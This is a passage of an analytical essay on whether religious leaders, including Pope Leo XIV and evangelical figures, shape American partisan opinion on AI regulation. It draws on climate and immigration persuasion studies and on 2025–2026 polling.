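A fairer complaint is that readers did not always know FLI was helping. The Christian Post and Fox News covered the letter to Trump without mentioning it. A conservative who discovered the connection later might feel deceived, even if he still agreed with the letter. FLI's religious outreach is public, so Moore would have risked little by mentioning its help.

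AI companies also court religious leaders. Boyd told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "some aspect of PR" in their approaches, though he also thought they were belatedly recognising a moral obligation. His own employer has an interest in religious support too, so readers can fairly ask the same questions about its motives.

This outside help may prevent a repeat of 1983, when the Catholic bishops left the distribution of their letter largely to chance. With FLI's support, the Institute for Security and Technology and AI and Faith are preparing teaching materials for congregations (*IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*). The first pilot involves evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle (*Religious Voices and Responsible AI*).

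### Speaking to a president as his allies

In 1983 the Catholic bishops publicly contradicted Reagan's nuclear policy, while the NAE stayed neutral on the freeze and its Washington director privately offered the White House help opposing it. Moore and Rodriguez differed from both groups by publicly asking a Republican president for restraint while belonging to his coalition.

This makes their warning hard to dismiss as Democratic and keeps them close to the president. In March 2026 Rodriguez was among the faith leaders who prayed with Trump in the Oval Office, according to NHCLC's *Faith Leaders Gather in Oval Office to Pray for President* (2026). That does not show that anyone there discussed AI, but allies can raise a subject privately, so the missing council does not prove they have had no influence.

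The drawback was that the signatories could not easily tell Trump he was wrong. Perrigo noticed that their letter implied a different approach from that of Trump's advisers, many of whom dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control. But the signatories never mentioned this disagreement, and a Trump supporter could have read the letter as praise for existing policy. They also did not mention the ban on state AI laws in the budget bill, which the House passed the day after they published the letter.

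By telling Trump that they did not want AI to slow down, they also made it harder to ask for a delay if companies came close to building a machine that nobody could control. When Trump rejected any slowdown in September 2026, an ally who wanted to ask for one would have had to contradict both the president and the letter.

At least one figure on the right made a specific demand. In November 2025, while Trump was calling for federal preemption, Staver signed a letter to Congress opposing it. The letter did not mention Trump.

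## What do studies of climate and immigration show about religious messengers?

Religious leaders can persuade some believers on an issue that already divides the parties, but usually not many. After Pope Francis published an encyclical on the environment in 2015, concern about climate change rose among American Catholics, although conservatives who had heard of the encyclical tended to doubt his authority on the subject. White evangelical Republicans became more supportive of immigration reform after evangelical leaders campaigned for it, while other Republicans became less supportive.

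Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attributes a statement on AI to a pope, pastor or church. Climate and immigration are the nearest substitutes because on both, religious leaders took a position that people already associated with Democrats, and researchers interviewed some of the same people before and afterwards.

### Did Francis change views on climate?

Pope Francis released his encyclical, *Laudato si'*, on June 18, 2015. He cited the scientific consensus that the world was warming, warned that the poor would suffer most and called action a moral duty. American Catholics were already divided by party over climate change before the encyclical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* reports that 62% of Catholic Democrats, but only 24% of Catholic Republicans, had believed that human activity was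 changing the climate.

Nan Li and her colleagues at the center interviewed 1,381 adults by telephone a week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both groups. In the second group, 29% had heard of the encyclical. Overall, they were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not. But liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics divided the same way. Li concluded that the encyclical had backfired with conservatives.

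The comparison does not establish that conclusion. People who follow politics closely hear more news and often hold stronger opinions, so conservatives who had heard of the encyclical might already have doubted climate change for years. Li's team checked this with 602 people interviewed both before and after the release. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change. A modest backlash could go undetected in a group that small, but the evidence for one is weak.

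Asheley Landrum and several colleagues examined the same 602 people more closely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* reports that the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they expected it to hurt the poor most. Landrum's team did find an indirect effect, in that liberals who knew of the encyclical came to see Francis as more credible on climate, and people who found him credible agreed more with his message. In Landrum's words, "the Pope excited his base". But people may also call a pope credible because they already agree with him.

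Edward Maibach and his colleagues at George Mason and Yale universities waited longer. For their report "The Francis Effect", they surveyed the same 905 people, 222 of them Catholic, in the spring and again in the autumn, according to Commonweal. By then Francis had also visited the United States. The National Catholic Reporter published these results:

| Answer in autumn 2015 | All Americans | Catholics |
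|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 66% (up 4 points) | 74% (up 10 points) |
| Concerned about it | about 60% (up 8 points) | about 60% (up 11 points) |
| It will harm the world's poor | 61% (up 12 points) | 62% (up 20 points) |
| Had heard of the encyclical | 19% (up 14 points) | 24% (up 16 points) |

The share of Catholics who were certain that warming was happening rose from 31% to 44%, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015). But everyone in the survey was also exposed to other news that summer, including reports of severe drought, so the totals cannot show how much of the rise was due to Pope Francis. The respondents' own accounts don't settle this either, because about a third of Catholics said he had influenced their views on global warming, yet only 4% said those views had changed in the past year.

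Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tried to isolate the encyclical's effect by comparing Catholics in the same panel who went to church at least weekly with everyone else. They assumed that the drought and other news would have affected both groups equally. The weekly churchgoers moved further towards wanting Congress, the president, companies and citizens to do more about global warming. The evidence was weaker that they came to see it as a religious issue, and that sceptics among them became surer it was happening. For each of these two findings, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 7 or 8 times in 100 if the encyclical had made no difference.

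The Catholics closest to the Church shifted most, as they did on military spending in 1984. This is fairly good evidence that a pope can influence his most committed followers on a partisan subject. But the shift is an average for all weekly churchgoers, so Democrats could account for most of it.

### Liking the pope and believing him

Francis's stand on climate did little harm to his popularity. In a September 2015 poll of 911 adults by the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College, 27% said his stand had improved their opinion of him and 6% said it had lowered their opinion, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Even among evangelicals, 18% said it had improved their opinion and 10% said it had lowered it.

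However, nearly half of Republicans in a 2015 YouGov poll did not trust the pope at all on climate. Li's team found that conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical gave him less credibility on climate than those who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew of it gave him more. Among the people interviewed twice, conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their rating of him, so their faith may have had some effect.

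Republican politicians had shown Catholics how to disagree politely with Pope Francis. Jeb Bush, a Catholic who was running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from his pope. Rick Santorum, also a Catholic, thought the Church should leave science to scientists. Neither had to criticise Francis's character or leave the Church. A Catholic could still admire the pope and decide that he was speaking outside his field, much as Catholics in 1983 could accept the bishops' moral principles and reject their judgment about missiles.

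Before the encyclical, devout Catholics trusted Pope Francis only slightly more than others did on global warming. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy report that weekly churchgoers rated their trust in him as a source on the subject at an average of 2.83 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.53 from everyone else. A difference that small could be due to chance.

### Why researchers reached different conclusions

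Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Li and Landrum measured opinion about two weeks after the encyclical's release, when conservative commentators were attacking it. Maibach's team waited until after a popular visit, and Li's team thought news coverage might have become less hostile by then.

The researchers also made different comparisons. Li's main analysis compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not, which mixes the letter's influence with differences that already existed between the two groups. Maibach's team followed the same people over time but had no comparison group that Francis could not have reached. Only an experiment that assigns people at random avoids both problems.

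In one such national experiment, with 1,212 adults, a brief exposure to Pope Francis made people, especially Republicans, more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and made Democrats feel more personally responsible. The effects were stronger among people who already knew his position, so the exposure probably worked partly as a reminder. Researchers asked for opinions immediately afterward, so the study didn't test whether the effects lasted, and regarding climate change as a moral issue is very different from supporting a law.

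Landrum (2022) reviewed this research with a co-author and found strong evidence that conservatives and liberals responded differently. They also found small overall increases in concern and in the pope's credibility, though these may have been temporary. The two findings are compatible because average concern can rise while the gap between liberals and conservatives widens.

The encyclical also had the distribution problem that weakened the bishops' letter. Fewer than two in five churchgoing Catholics heard about it from their priest in the first month, according to *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical* (2015). Religion News Service reported that by the autumn, 56% of Catholics had come across the pope's views on global warming in the media, while 18% had heard them discussed at least a little in church. So most Catholics who knew of his position probably learned of it from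 the news, often alongside politicians' reactions.

The encyclical may have done more to motivate people who already agreed. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser‐Renouf and colleagues, 2017) used Maibach's panel to examine how people acted on their opinions. Among those already worried about climate change, people who had heard more of Francis's message became more willing to join a campaign and more likely to reward companies for their climate policies. They were not significantly more likely to contact a government official, which is the action a senator would notice. Participants reported for themselves how much they had heard, and people who take up a cause may also pay more attention to a pope who supports it.

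### When evangelicals hear from their own leaders

A message from a pope is a poor test of how much influence evangelicals' own leaders have. In a Pew Research Center experiment that cited both, described in *Appendix* (Alper, 2022), researchers divided more than 3,000 adults into three groups. One group read that many religious leaders, including Pope Francis and leaders of the National Association of Evangelicals and the National Council of Churches, saw a moral and religious duty to reduce harm to the environment. Another read a similar appeal from scientists, and the third read nothing.

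The religious appeal had almost no effect overall. People who read it were 1 percentage point less likely than those who read nothing to say that humans were doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm. Catholics became more likely to say this after reading either the religious appeal or the scientists' appeal, so the pope's name may have added nothing. White evangelicals became 10 points less likely to say it after reading the religious appeal, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The appeal named a pope and a liberal church council alongside the evangelical association, so it is unclear which of them evangelicals might have reacted against. Neither appeal significantly changed how much people thought they should sacrifice for future generations.

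The immigration case is easier to interpret because evangelical leaders spoke for themselves. In 2013 a coalition called the Evangelical Immigration Table campaigned for immigration reform. Russell Moore, who then led the Southern Baptists' policy arm, spoke at one of its press conferences. The coalition bought radio advertisements in 16 states, and its organisers approached pastors in most of those states.

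The political scientist Michele Margolis interviewed the same sample of 2,000 adults in February 2013, September 2013 and February 2014. In the states with advertisements, white evangelical opposition to reform fell from 62% to 47% over the year, according to the Evangelical Immigration Table's *ICYMI* (2014). The coalition had an interest in publicising that figure, and opposition could have fallen for other reasons. A comparison between states is more useful. White evangelical Republicans moved further towards reform where the advertisements ran than where they did not, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelical Ads Changed Attitudes on Immigration, Study Finds*, which called the campaign's success "modest". Since the organisers were working in most of the same places, it is hard to tell whether the radio advertisements or the pastors caused the change.

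Margolis (2018) published the finished research in *How far does social group influence reach*. Djupe (2017), a political scientist who summarised the results before publication, wrote that the research included a national experiment using the coalition's own language. The religious message influenced attitudes, and evangelical voters cared who had sent it. Over time, evangelical Republicans became more supportive of reform while other Republicans became less so.

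This is better evidence for religious influence than anything from the climate encyclical. Evangelical Republicans faced conflicting pressures from their religious leaders and their party, and on average they moved towards their religious leaders and away from the rest of their party. A religious message can still have some effect after a party hardens its position. After Trump had made restricting refugees a Republican cause, researchers gave white evangelical Republicans a message about the Christian duty to care for vulnerable strangers. The message made their answers more favourable to refugees on some questions but not others.

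The immigration campaign may have done better than Francis for several reasons. Its leaders belonged to the group they were addressing, and listeners could hear the message on the radio and then from a pastor. Republicans in Congress were also divided over immigration reform in 2013, so evangelicals had no single party line to defy. No one has tested the same message on both subjects, so it is unclear which of these reasons mattered.

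### Would AI be different?

Francis entered the climate debate late, when Catholics in the two parties were already 38 points apart on whether humans were causing climate change. Conservatives who heard him already had opinions on the issue, and politicians they trusted had given them arguments to defend those opinions. Views on AI divide less along party lines, and many people have no settled view. Francis's failure to persuade conservatives may therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond to Leo.

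But weak party lines also help party leaders, who could speak later and undo a church's early success. Trump has already dismissed the need for AI guardrails. The climate research cannot show whether a pope who speaks early would delay a partisan split or help cause one, because the split over climate came first.

In Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's analysis, Catholics who became more certain that warming was happening also became more supportive of action. Coming to see warming as a religious issue was less strongly linked to support. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that citing a scientific consensus helped Francis. Leo has less scientific agreement to cite, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and he has relied mainly on moral principles. If moral arguments alone do little to change what people want from government, he may persuade Catholics that AI is a religious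 concern without increasing their support for any law.

Doubts about a messenger's expertise probably do carry over to AI. A Republican who dislikes a proposed rule on AI can say that popes understand theology and not software, just as Santorum told the Church to leave science to scientists. Evangelical leaders have an advantage here with Republicans, but only if they ask for something. The immigration coalition pressed for a reform that other Republicans were turning against, and it paid for radio ads to promote it. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez's letter to Trump gave even sympathetic readers little reason to change their minds about policy.

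Researchers could settle some of this with an experiment that gives Catholics in both parties the same argument for the same AI rule, attributed to Leo, a local priest, a computer scientist or nobody. Half of each group would then read an objection from Trump. Researchers would ask separately about the rule, the speaker and the speaker's knowledge of AI to learn whether people had rejected the argument or only the person making it. They would interview people again some weeks later to see whether any change had lasted. To detect a 10-point difference reliably, they would need about 390 people in each of 16 groups, or more than 6,000 Catholics.

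## Have Pope Leo and caution about AI become partisan in the United States?

Americans' views of Pope Leo differ more by party than they did at his election, probably because he quarrelled with President Trump over the war in Iran. Caution about AI is less partisan. Most Republicans still want stricter rules on AI, although they are less likely than Democrats to think it is moving too fast and Trump has told them that the danger is a hoax. Religion probably does not explain why the parties agree as much as they do, because most Americans were worried about AI before Leo published his encyclical.

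### The quarrel over Iran

In April 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, Trump warned that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran's leaders opened the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours Leo called his words "truly unacceptable". Trump then posted that the pope was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", and claimed that Leo had become pope only because Trump was president. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said the pope should "be careful" when talking about religion. Leo replied that he had "no fear of the Trump administration", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump*.

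They also disagreed about immigration. On the eve of the country's 250th anniversary, Leo accepted a medal in Philadelphia by video link and praised immigration in his speech. He spent July 4 visiting migrants in the Mediterranean.

This was a more open break than anything between Reagan and the bishops in the 1980s. Trump insulted the pope by name, which won him little support among Catholics. Smith reported that in a Pew Research Center survey that began in late May, 51% of Catholics said Trump had been too critical of Leo, while 19% said Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration.

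### Leo's standing with each party

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share with a favourable view of Leo fell from 84% to 72% among Catholic Republicans and from 89% to 84% among Catholic Democrats, according to Smith. Unfavourable views rose from 6% to 22% among Catholic Republicans and from 2% to 5% among Catholic Democrats. The gap between the parties in favourable views grew from 5 points to 12, although most Catholic Republicans still viewed him favourably.

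Pew began interviewing on May 26, the day after Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*, and finished on June 1. Respondents had had weeks to take sides over Iran but at most a week to hear about the encyclical, so there is little reason to attribute the fall to his views on AI. The two surveys were ten months apart, so they don't show when the fall happened. Some Republicans may have begun to view him less favorably before April because of immigration.

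Catholic Republicans were divided. Smith found that 28% thought only Leo had been too critical, 21% thought only Trump had, 11% blamed both, and 40% blamed neither or did not answer. Catholic Democrats were much more united. Only 3% thought Leo had been too critical of the administration, and 26% thought he had not been critical enough. Democrats in this last group may also be a difficulty for Leo, because he would lose more Republicans if he satisfied them.

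PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* found the same 12-point gap, with 79% of Catholic Democrats and 67% of Catholic Republicans viewing him favourably. The gap was smaller for Francis at a similar point in his papacy, in 2015, when 95% of Catholic Democrats and 90% of Catholic Republicans approved of him. But Smith noted that Catholics also differed by party over Francis in his later years, so a moderate gap may now be normal for any pope who comments on American politics.

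PRRI also found that 67% of the Catholics who liked Leo had an unfavourable view of Trump. Up to a third of Leo's Catholic admirers therefore did not dislike the president. A church can sometimes influence people under this kind of cross-pressure, whereas Catholics who already reject Trump don't need the pope's help to disagree with him about AI.

Outside the Church, Leo's ratings are much more partisan. In an August 2026 poll of likely Pennsylvania voters, 75% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans viewed him favourably, while 7% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Don Levy, who supervises polling at the Siena Research Institute, thought the dispute over Iran was the likely reason.

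That 40% and Pew's 72% describe different groups, so they don't show that Leo's Republican support collapsed over the summer. Pew's figure was for Catholics nationwide, and the Pennsylvania figure was for Republicans in one state, of any religion or none. Among Pennsylvania's Catholic voters, 81% liked him.

AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) is a fairer baseline for the Pennsylvania result. This national poll of all adults, taken a month after Leo's election, found that 48% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans liked him, and that 46% of Americans did not know enough to have an opinion.

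| Poll | Who answered | Democrats favourable | Republicans favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, June 2025 | All US adults | 48% | 42% |
| Pew, August 2025 | US Catholics | 89% | 84% |
| Pew, May–June 2026 | US Catholics | 84% | 72% |
| PRRI, about a year into his papacy | US Catholics | 79% | 67% |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026 | Likely voters in Pennsylvania | 75% | 40% |

If Pennsylvania is like the rest of the country, many Democrats who had no opinion of Leo in 2025 have come to like him, while Republicans who had no opinion have mostly come to dislike him. Most Catholic Republicans still like him, but he would have trouble reaching Republicans in general.

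### "Hoax" and "fake news"

The disagreement between Trump and Leo spread to AI in September 2026. On September 14, after several heads of AI companies called for more government oversight, Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

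Republicans who had never thought about runaway AI could learn from these posts which side to take. Jerry Falwell's labels for supporters of the nuclear freeze had worked similarly, but Falwell was a preacher with an advertising budget, not the leader of his party as Trump is.

A White House official later said the hoax was Democrats using concern about AI to score points before the midterm elections (Lotz, 2026, *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*). This was a narrower claim than Trump's own posts, which had denied the danger itself. A Republican could accept the official's explanation and still want rules for AI.

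Leo responded on September 28, on a flight home from France, when a journalist asked what the United States and China should do to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. He said he was not in "panic mode", but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. "I don't think that is fake news, as some have said," he added. He also criticised Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for opposing limits and government regulation.

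Leo did not name Trump in that answer, but ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) presented it as a rebuff to him and listed AI as "another area of disagreement" between the two men. It also reported that Leo's encyclical had called for slowing AI down, an idea Trump had rejected.

At the encyclical's launch in May, Leo had kept to general principles and did not address Trump's policy. That was harder on the plane because whether the researchers' warnings deserve attention or are a hoax is partly a factual question, and Trump had already answered it. Leo could hardly have refused to discuss the subject of his own encyclical, but his answer gave Republicans who were angry with him about Iran a reason to connect that quarrel with AI.

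The next day Trump met technology executives at the White House, which had planned the meeting before the pope spoke. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies face no stated consequences for breaking the accord, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026).

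In an executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The new name may confuse voters, because campaigners who want to ban superintelligence are not trying to ban every chatbot a federal agency uses.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Leo had asked governments in his encyclical to regulate those companies, so Vance, the most senior Catholic in the administration, disagreed with the pope on this point.

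The accord still gave Republicans who liked both Trump and Leo a way to avoid choosing between them. They could say that Trump had obtained safeguards, much as Reagan's officials had said they agreed with the bishops. Two weeks after writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, Trump had signed on to outside audits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

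### A conservative objection to the encyclical

Some conservatives agreed with Leo about AI but disliked the politics of his encyclical. In *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, Daniel McCarthy, editor of the conservative journal Modern Age, accepted that AI must serve the human good and that a handful of executives have too much control over it. But he objected to Leo's confidence in the United Nations and other international bodies. Leo had praised democracy for keeping small elites from monopolising power, and McCarthy asked how democratic most of those bodies were. He thought Leo had embraced "a broadly liberal and internationalist agenda", with global warming on his "ideological checklist".

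McCarthy wanted a strong elected president to control AI because he thought a committee of governments, unions and scientists would be too slow. He advised Leo to appeal to Trump and learn to speak the language of Trump's voters.

Some of this is sound political advice. In a poll of registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. International cooperation was therefore one of the most partisan parts of Leo's message. His mention of global warming may also have hurt his credibility with conservatives. Conservatives who had heard of Francis's encyclical on the environment tended to doubt Francis's authority on the subject.

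But McCarthy's alternative depends on a president who wants to regulate AI, and Trump's posts in September suggest that he does not. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had already tried appealing to Trump's supporters in familiar terms in their letter of May 2025, and the council they asked for does not appear to exist. Even Trump, though, sees some value in international cooperation on AI. In September, according to ABC News, he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to explore a way for their countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

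### What voters in each party want

Most Democrats and Republicans want the government to restrain AI in some way. In a Fox News poll, 80% of respondents said regulation should prioritize protecting the public, while 19% chose promoting innovation. Protecting the public was the choice of 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a July survey in which voters in both parties strongly supported a federal agency to regulate AI and a government test to hold developers to account.

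Most people in each party also share two of Leo's priorities, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll from late September in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

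Differences appeared when the pollsters asked about speed or about building less:

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put protecting the public before innovation | Fox News, May 15–18 | 83% | 77% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% |
| Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 80% | 73% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | about 75% | about 50% |
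| Stricter government regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, ending October 5 | 80% | 61% |
| Limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, ending October 5 | 69% | 43% |

YouGov (2026) found a 5-point gap between the parties on whether AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC asked nearly the same question and found a gap of about 25 points. Trump's posts came between the two polls, so he may have persuaded some Republicans that the pace was fine. But the polls also used different samples and wording, and either could account for part of the change.

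The next poll in the table, *Trump and AI* (2026), makes a sudden change of opinion less likely. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the two days after Trump's "hoax" posts. Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%, almost as often as Democrats did. However, it is easy to say that safety comes first, and a Republican can say so while also believing that the United States must stay ahead of China.

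Competition with China probably explains much of the disagreement about how fast to develop AI. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. The nuclear freeze campaign addressed the same worry in the 1980s by asking both superpowers to stop at once. A pope who speaks to every country is well placed to ask for a simultaneous stop, but Republicans prefer the United States to act alone on AI rules.

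Republicans also seem unsure about Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, 商傳媒 reported. If Republicans treated AI as a test of party loyalty, many more of them would presumably back him on it.

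Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. The results may conflict because many Americans trust neither party on AI, including about 4 in 10 in the AP-NORC poll. Even among people in that poll who identified with a party, only about half thought their party was better on the issue.

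Polls are less helpful on federal preemption. A Fox News poll found that 51% of voters wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 39% wanted the same for state governments. Since voters could give both a large role, this doesn't show support for overriding the states.

### Votes in Congress and the 2026 elections

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment, arguing that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for privacy and for children online. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the ban.

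The vote count overstates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main champion in the Senate, joined the majority once it was clear he would lose. Some Republicans also voted more to defend their states' powers than to restrain AI. Still, almost every Republican senator voted to let states keep regulating AI, and none of them had to do so to please Democrats.

That autumn Trump asked Congress for a similar ban. When Congress left it out of the defence bill, he signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. By October 2026 Congress had still not passed a bill to regulate AI, according to 商傳媒, although Steve Bannon, a prominent ally of Trump, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, had both called for federal action.

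The local effects of data centres gave Republicans an easier reason to disagree with Trump. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Washington Letter* that several of the party's candidates broke with his call to build more data centres as polls showed voters growing wary. Candidates could do so without mentioning the risk that AI could end humanity or contradicting the president's claim that this risk was a hoax.

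In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. ABC News reported that AI had become a major campaign issue by late September, and that people in both parties were increasingly alarmed about how data centres would affect farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. But Scanlon reported that voters were still most concerned about economic issues a month before the election. So the Democratic victory was probably not a vote for AI regulation, and most Republicans who lost probably lost for other reasons.

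The result may still make AI more partisan. From January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which AI bills reach a vote, and Trump can veto any that pass. Republicans who supported stricter rules in principle will have to decide whether to support bills sponsored by Democrats. Republican senators faced a similar choice in 2010 over New START, a treaty that a Democratic president had signed, and 13 of them voted for it.

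### Does religion explain the agreement?

Leo does not appear to have created Americans' concern about AI, which was already high before he published his encyclical on May 25, 2026, and did not clearly rise afterward. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. In a YouGov poll on May 9–11, two weeks before the encyclical, 71% said AI was moving too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question just after the encyclical, the share was no higher than 71% among Democrats, Republicans or independents, so the overall share could not have been higher either.

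The parties already agreed before the encyclical came out. In a Fox News poll completed a week earlier, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted to put the public first. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose a negative answer when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked them to judge AI.

This evidence doesn't rule out an earlier religious influence, but one seems unlikely. Southern Baptists passed their resolution in 2023, and Francis called for a treaty on AI in 2024. Few Americans outside the churches noticed the resolution, and it would be odd if statements like these had changed opinion across the country when the much more famous encyclical had no effect.

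Polls by age give mixed evidence on whether churches are the main source of concern about AI. Older Americans go to church more often than younger ones, so if churches were the main source, older people should be the most worried. Fox News found that 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. But in the Annenberg survey, 53% of people under 30 judged AI negatively, compared with 32% of those 65 and over, and AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. The Fox News result may simply reflect older people's greater trust in government rules, whatever they think of AI.

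Comparing churchgoers with other people directly would be better, but Fox News and the Associated Press reported their results by party and age, not by religion. The results therefore don't show whether Republicans who attend Mass are more cautious about AI than Republicans who don't.

Concern about jobs is a more obvious explanation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%), according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). People can worry about losing jobs without the pope's guidance, and this worry predates the encyclical. In March, seven in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's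 *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night.

Children's safety has a similar appeal. It gave Blackburn a conservative reason to defend state laws. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who wants AI regulated, told Ortutay and Sanders that children and teenagers needed protection. Churches have made the same argument, most directly in the faith leaders' letters to Congress, but parents and teachers could have arrived at it on their own.

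Data centres are a weaker explanation for agreement between the parties. 43% of Republicans wanted to limit them, far fewer than wanted stricter regulation of AI. Opposition to data centres may matter more to politicians than the national figures suggest, because people who live near one can see it and may blame it for their electricity bills.

Opinion did move toward the religious leaders' position on AI in military targeting. In the October poll, 57% of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025, 商傳媒 reported. Between those dates, Leo published his encyclical and a group of faith leaders wrote to Congress asking it to require human approval for such strikes. But Americans also watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, and the United States fought a war with Iran. Any of these could have changed people's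 minds, and the news from Iran reached far more people than the faith leaders' letter did.
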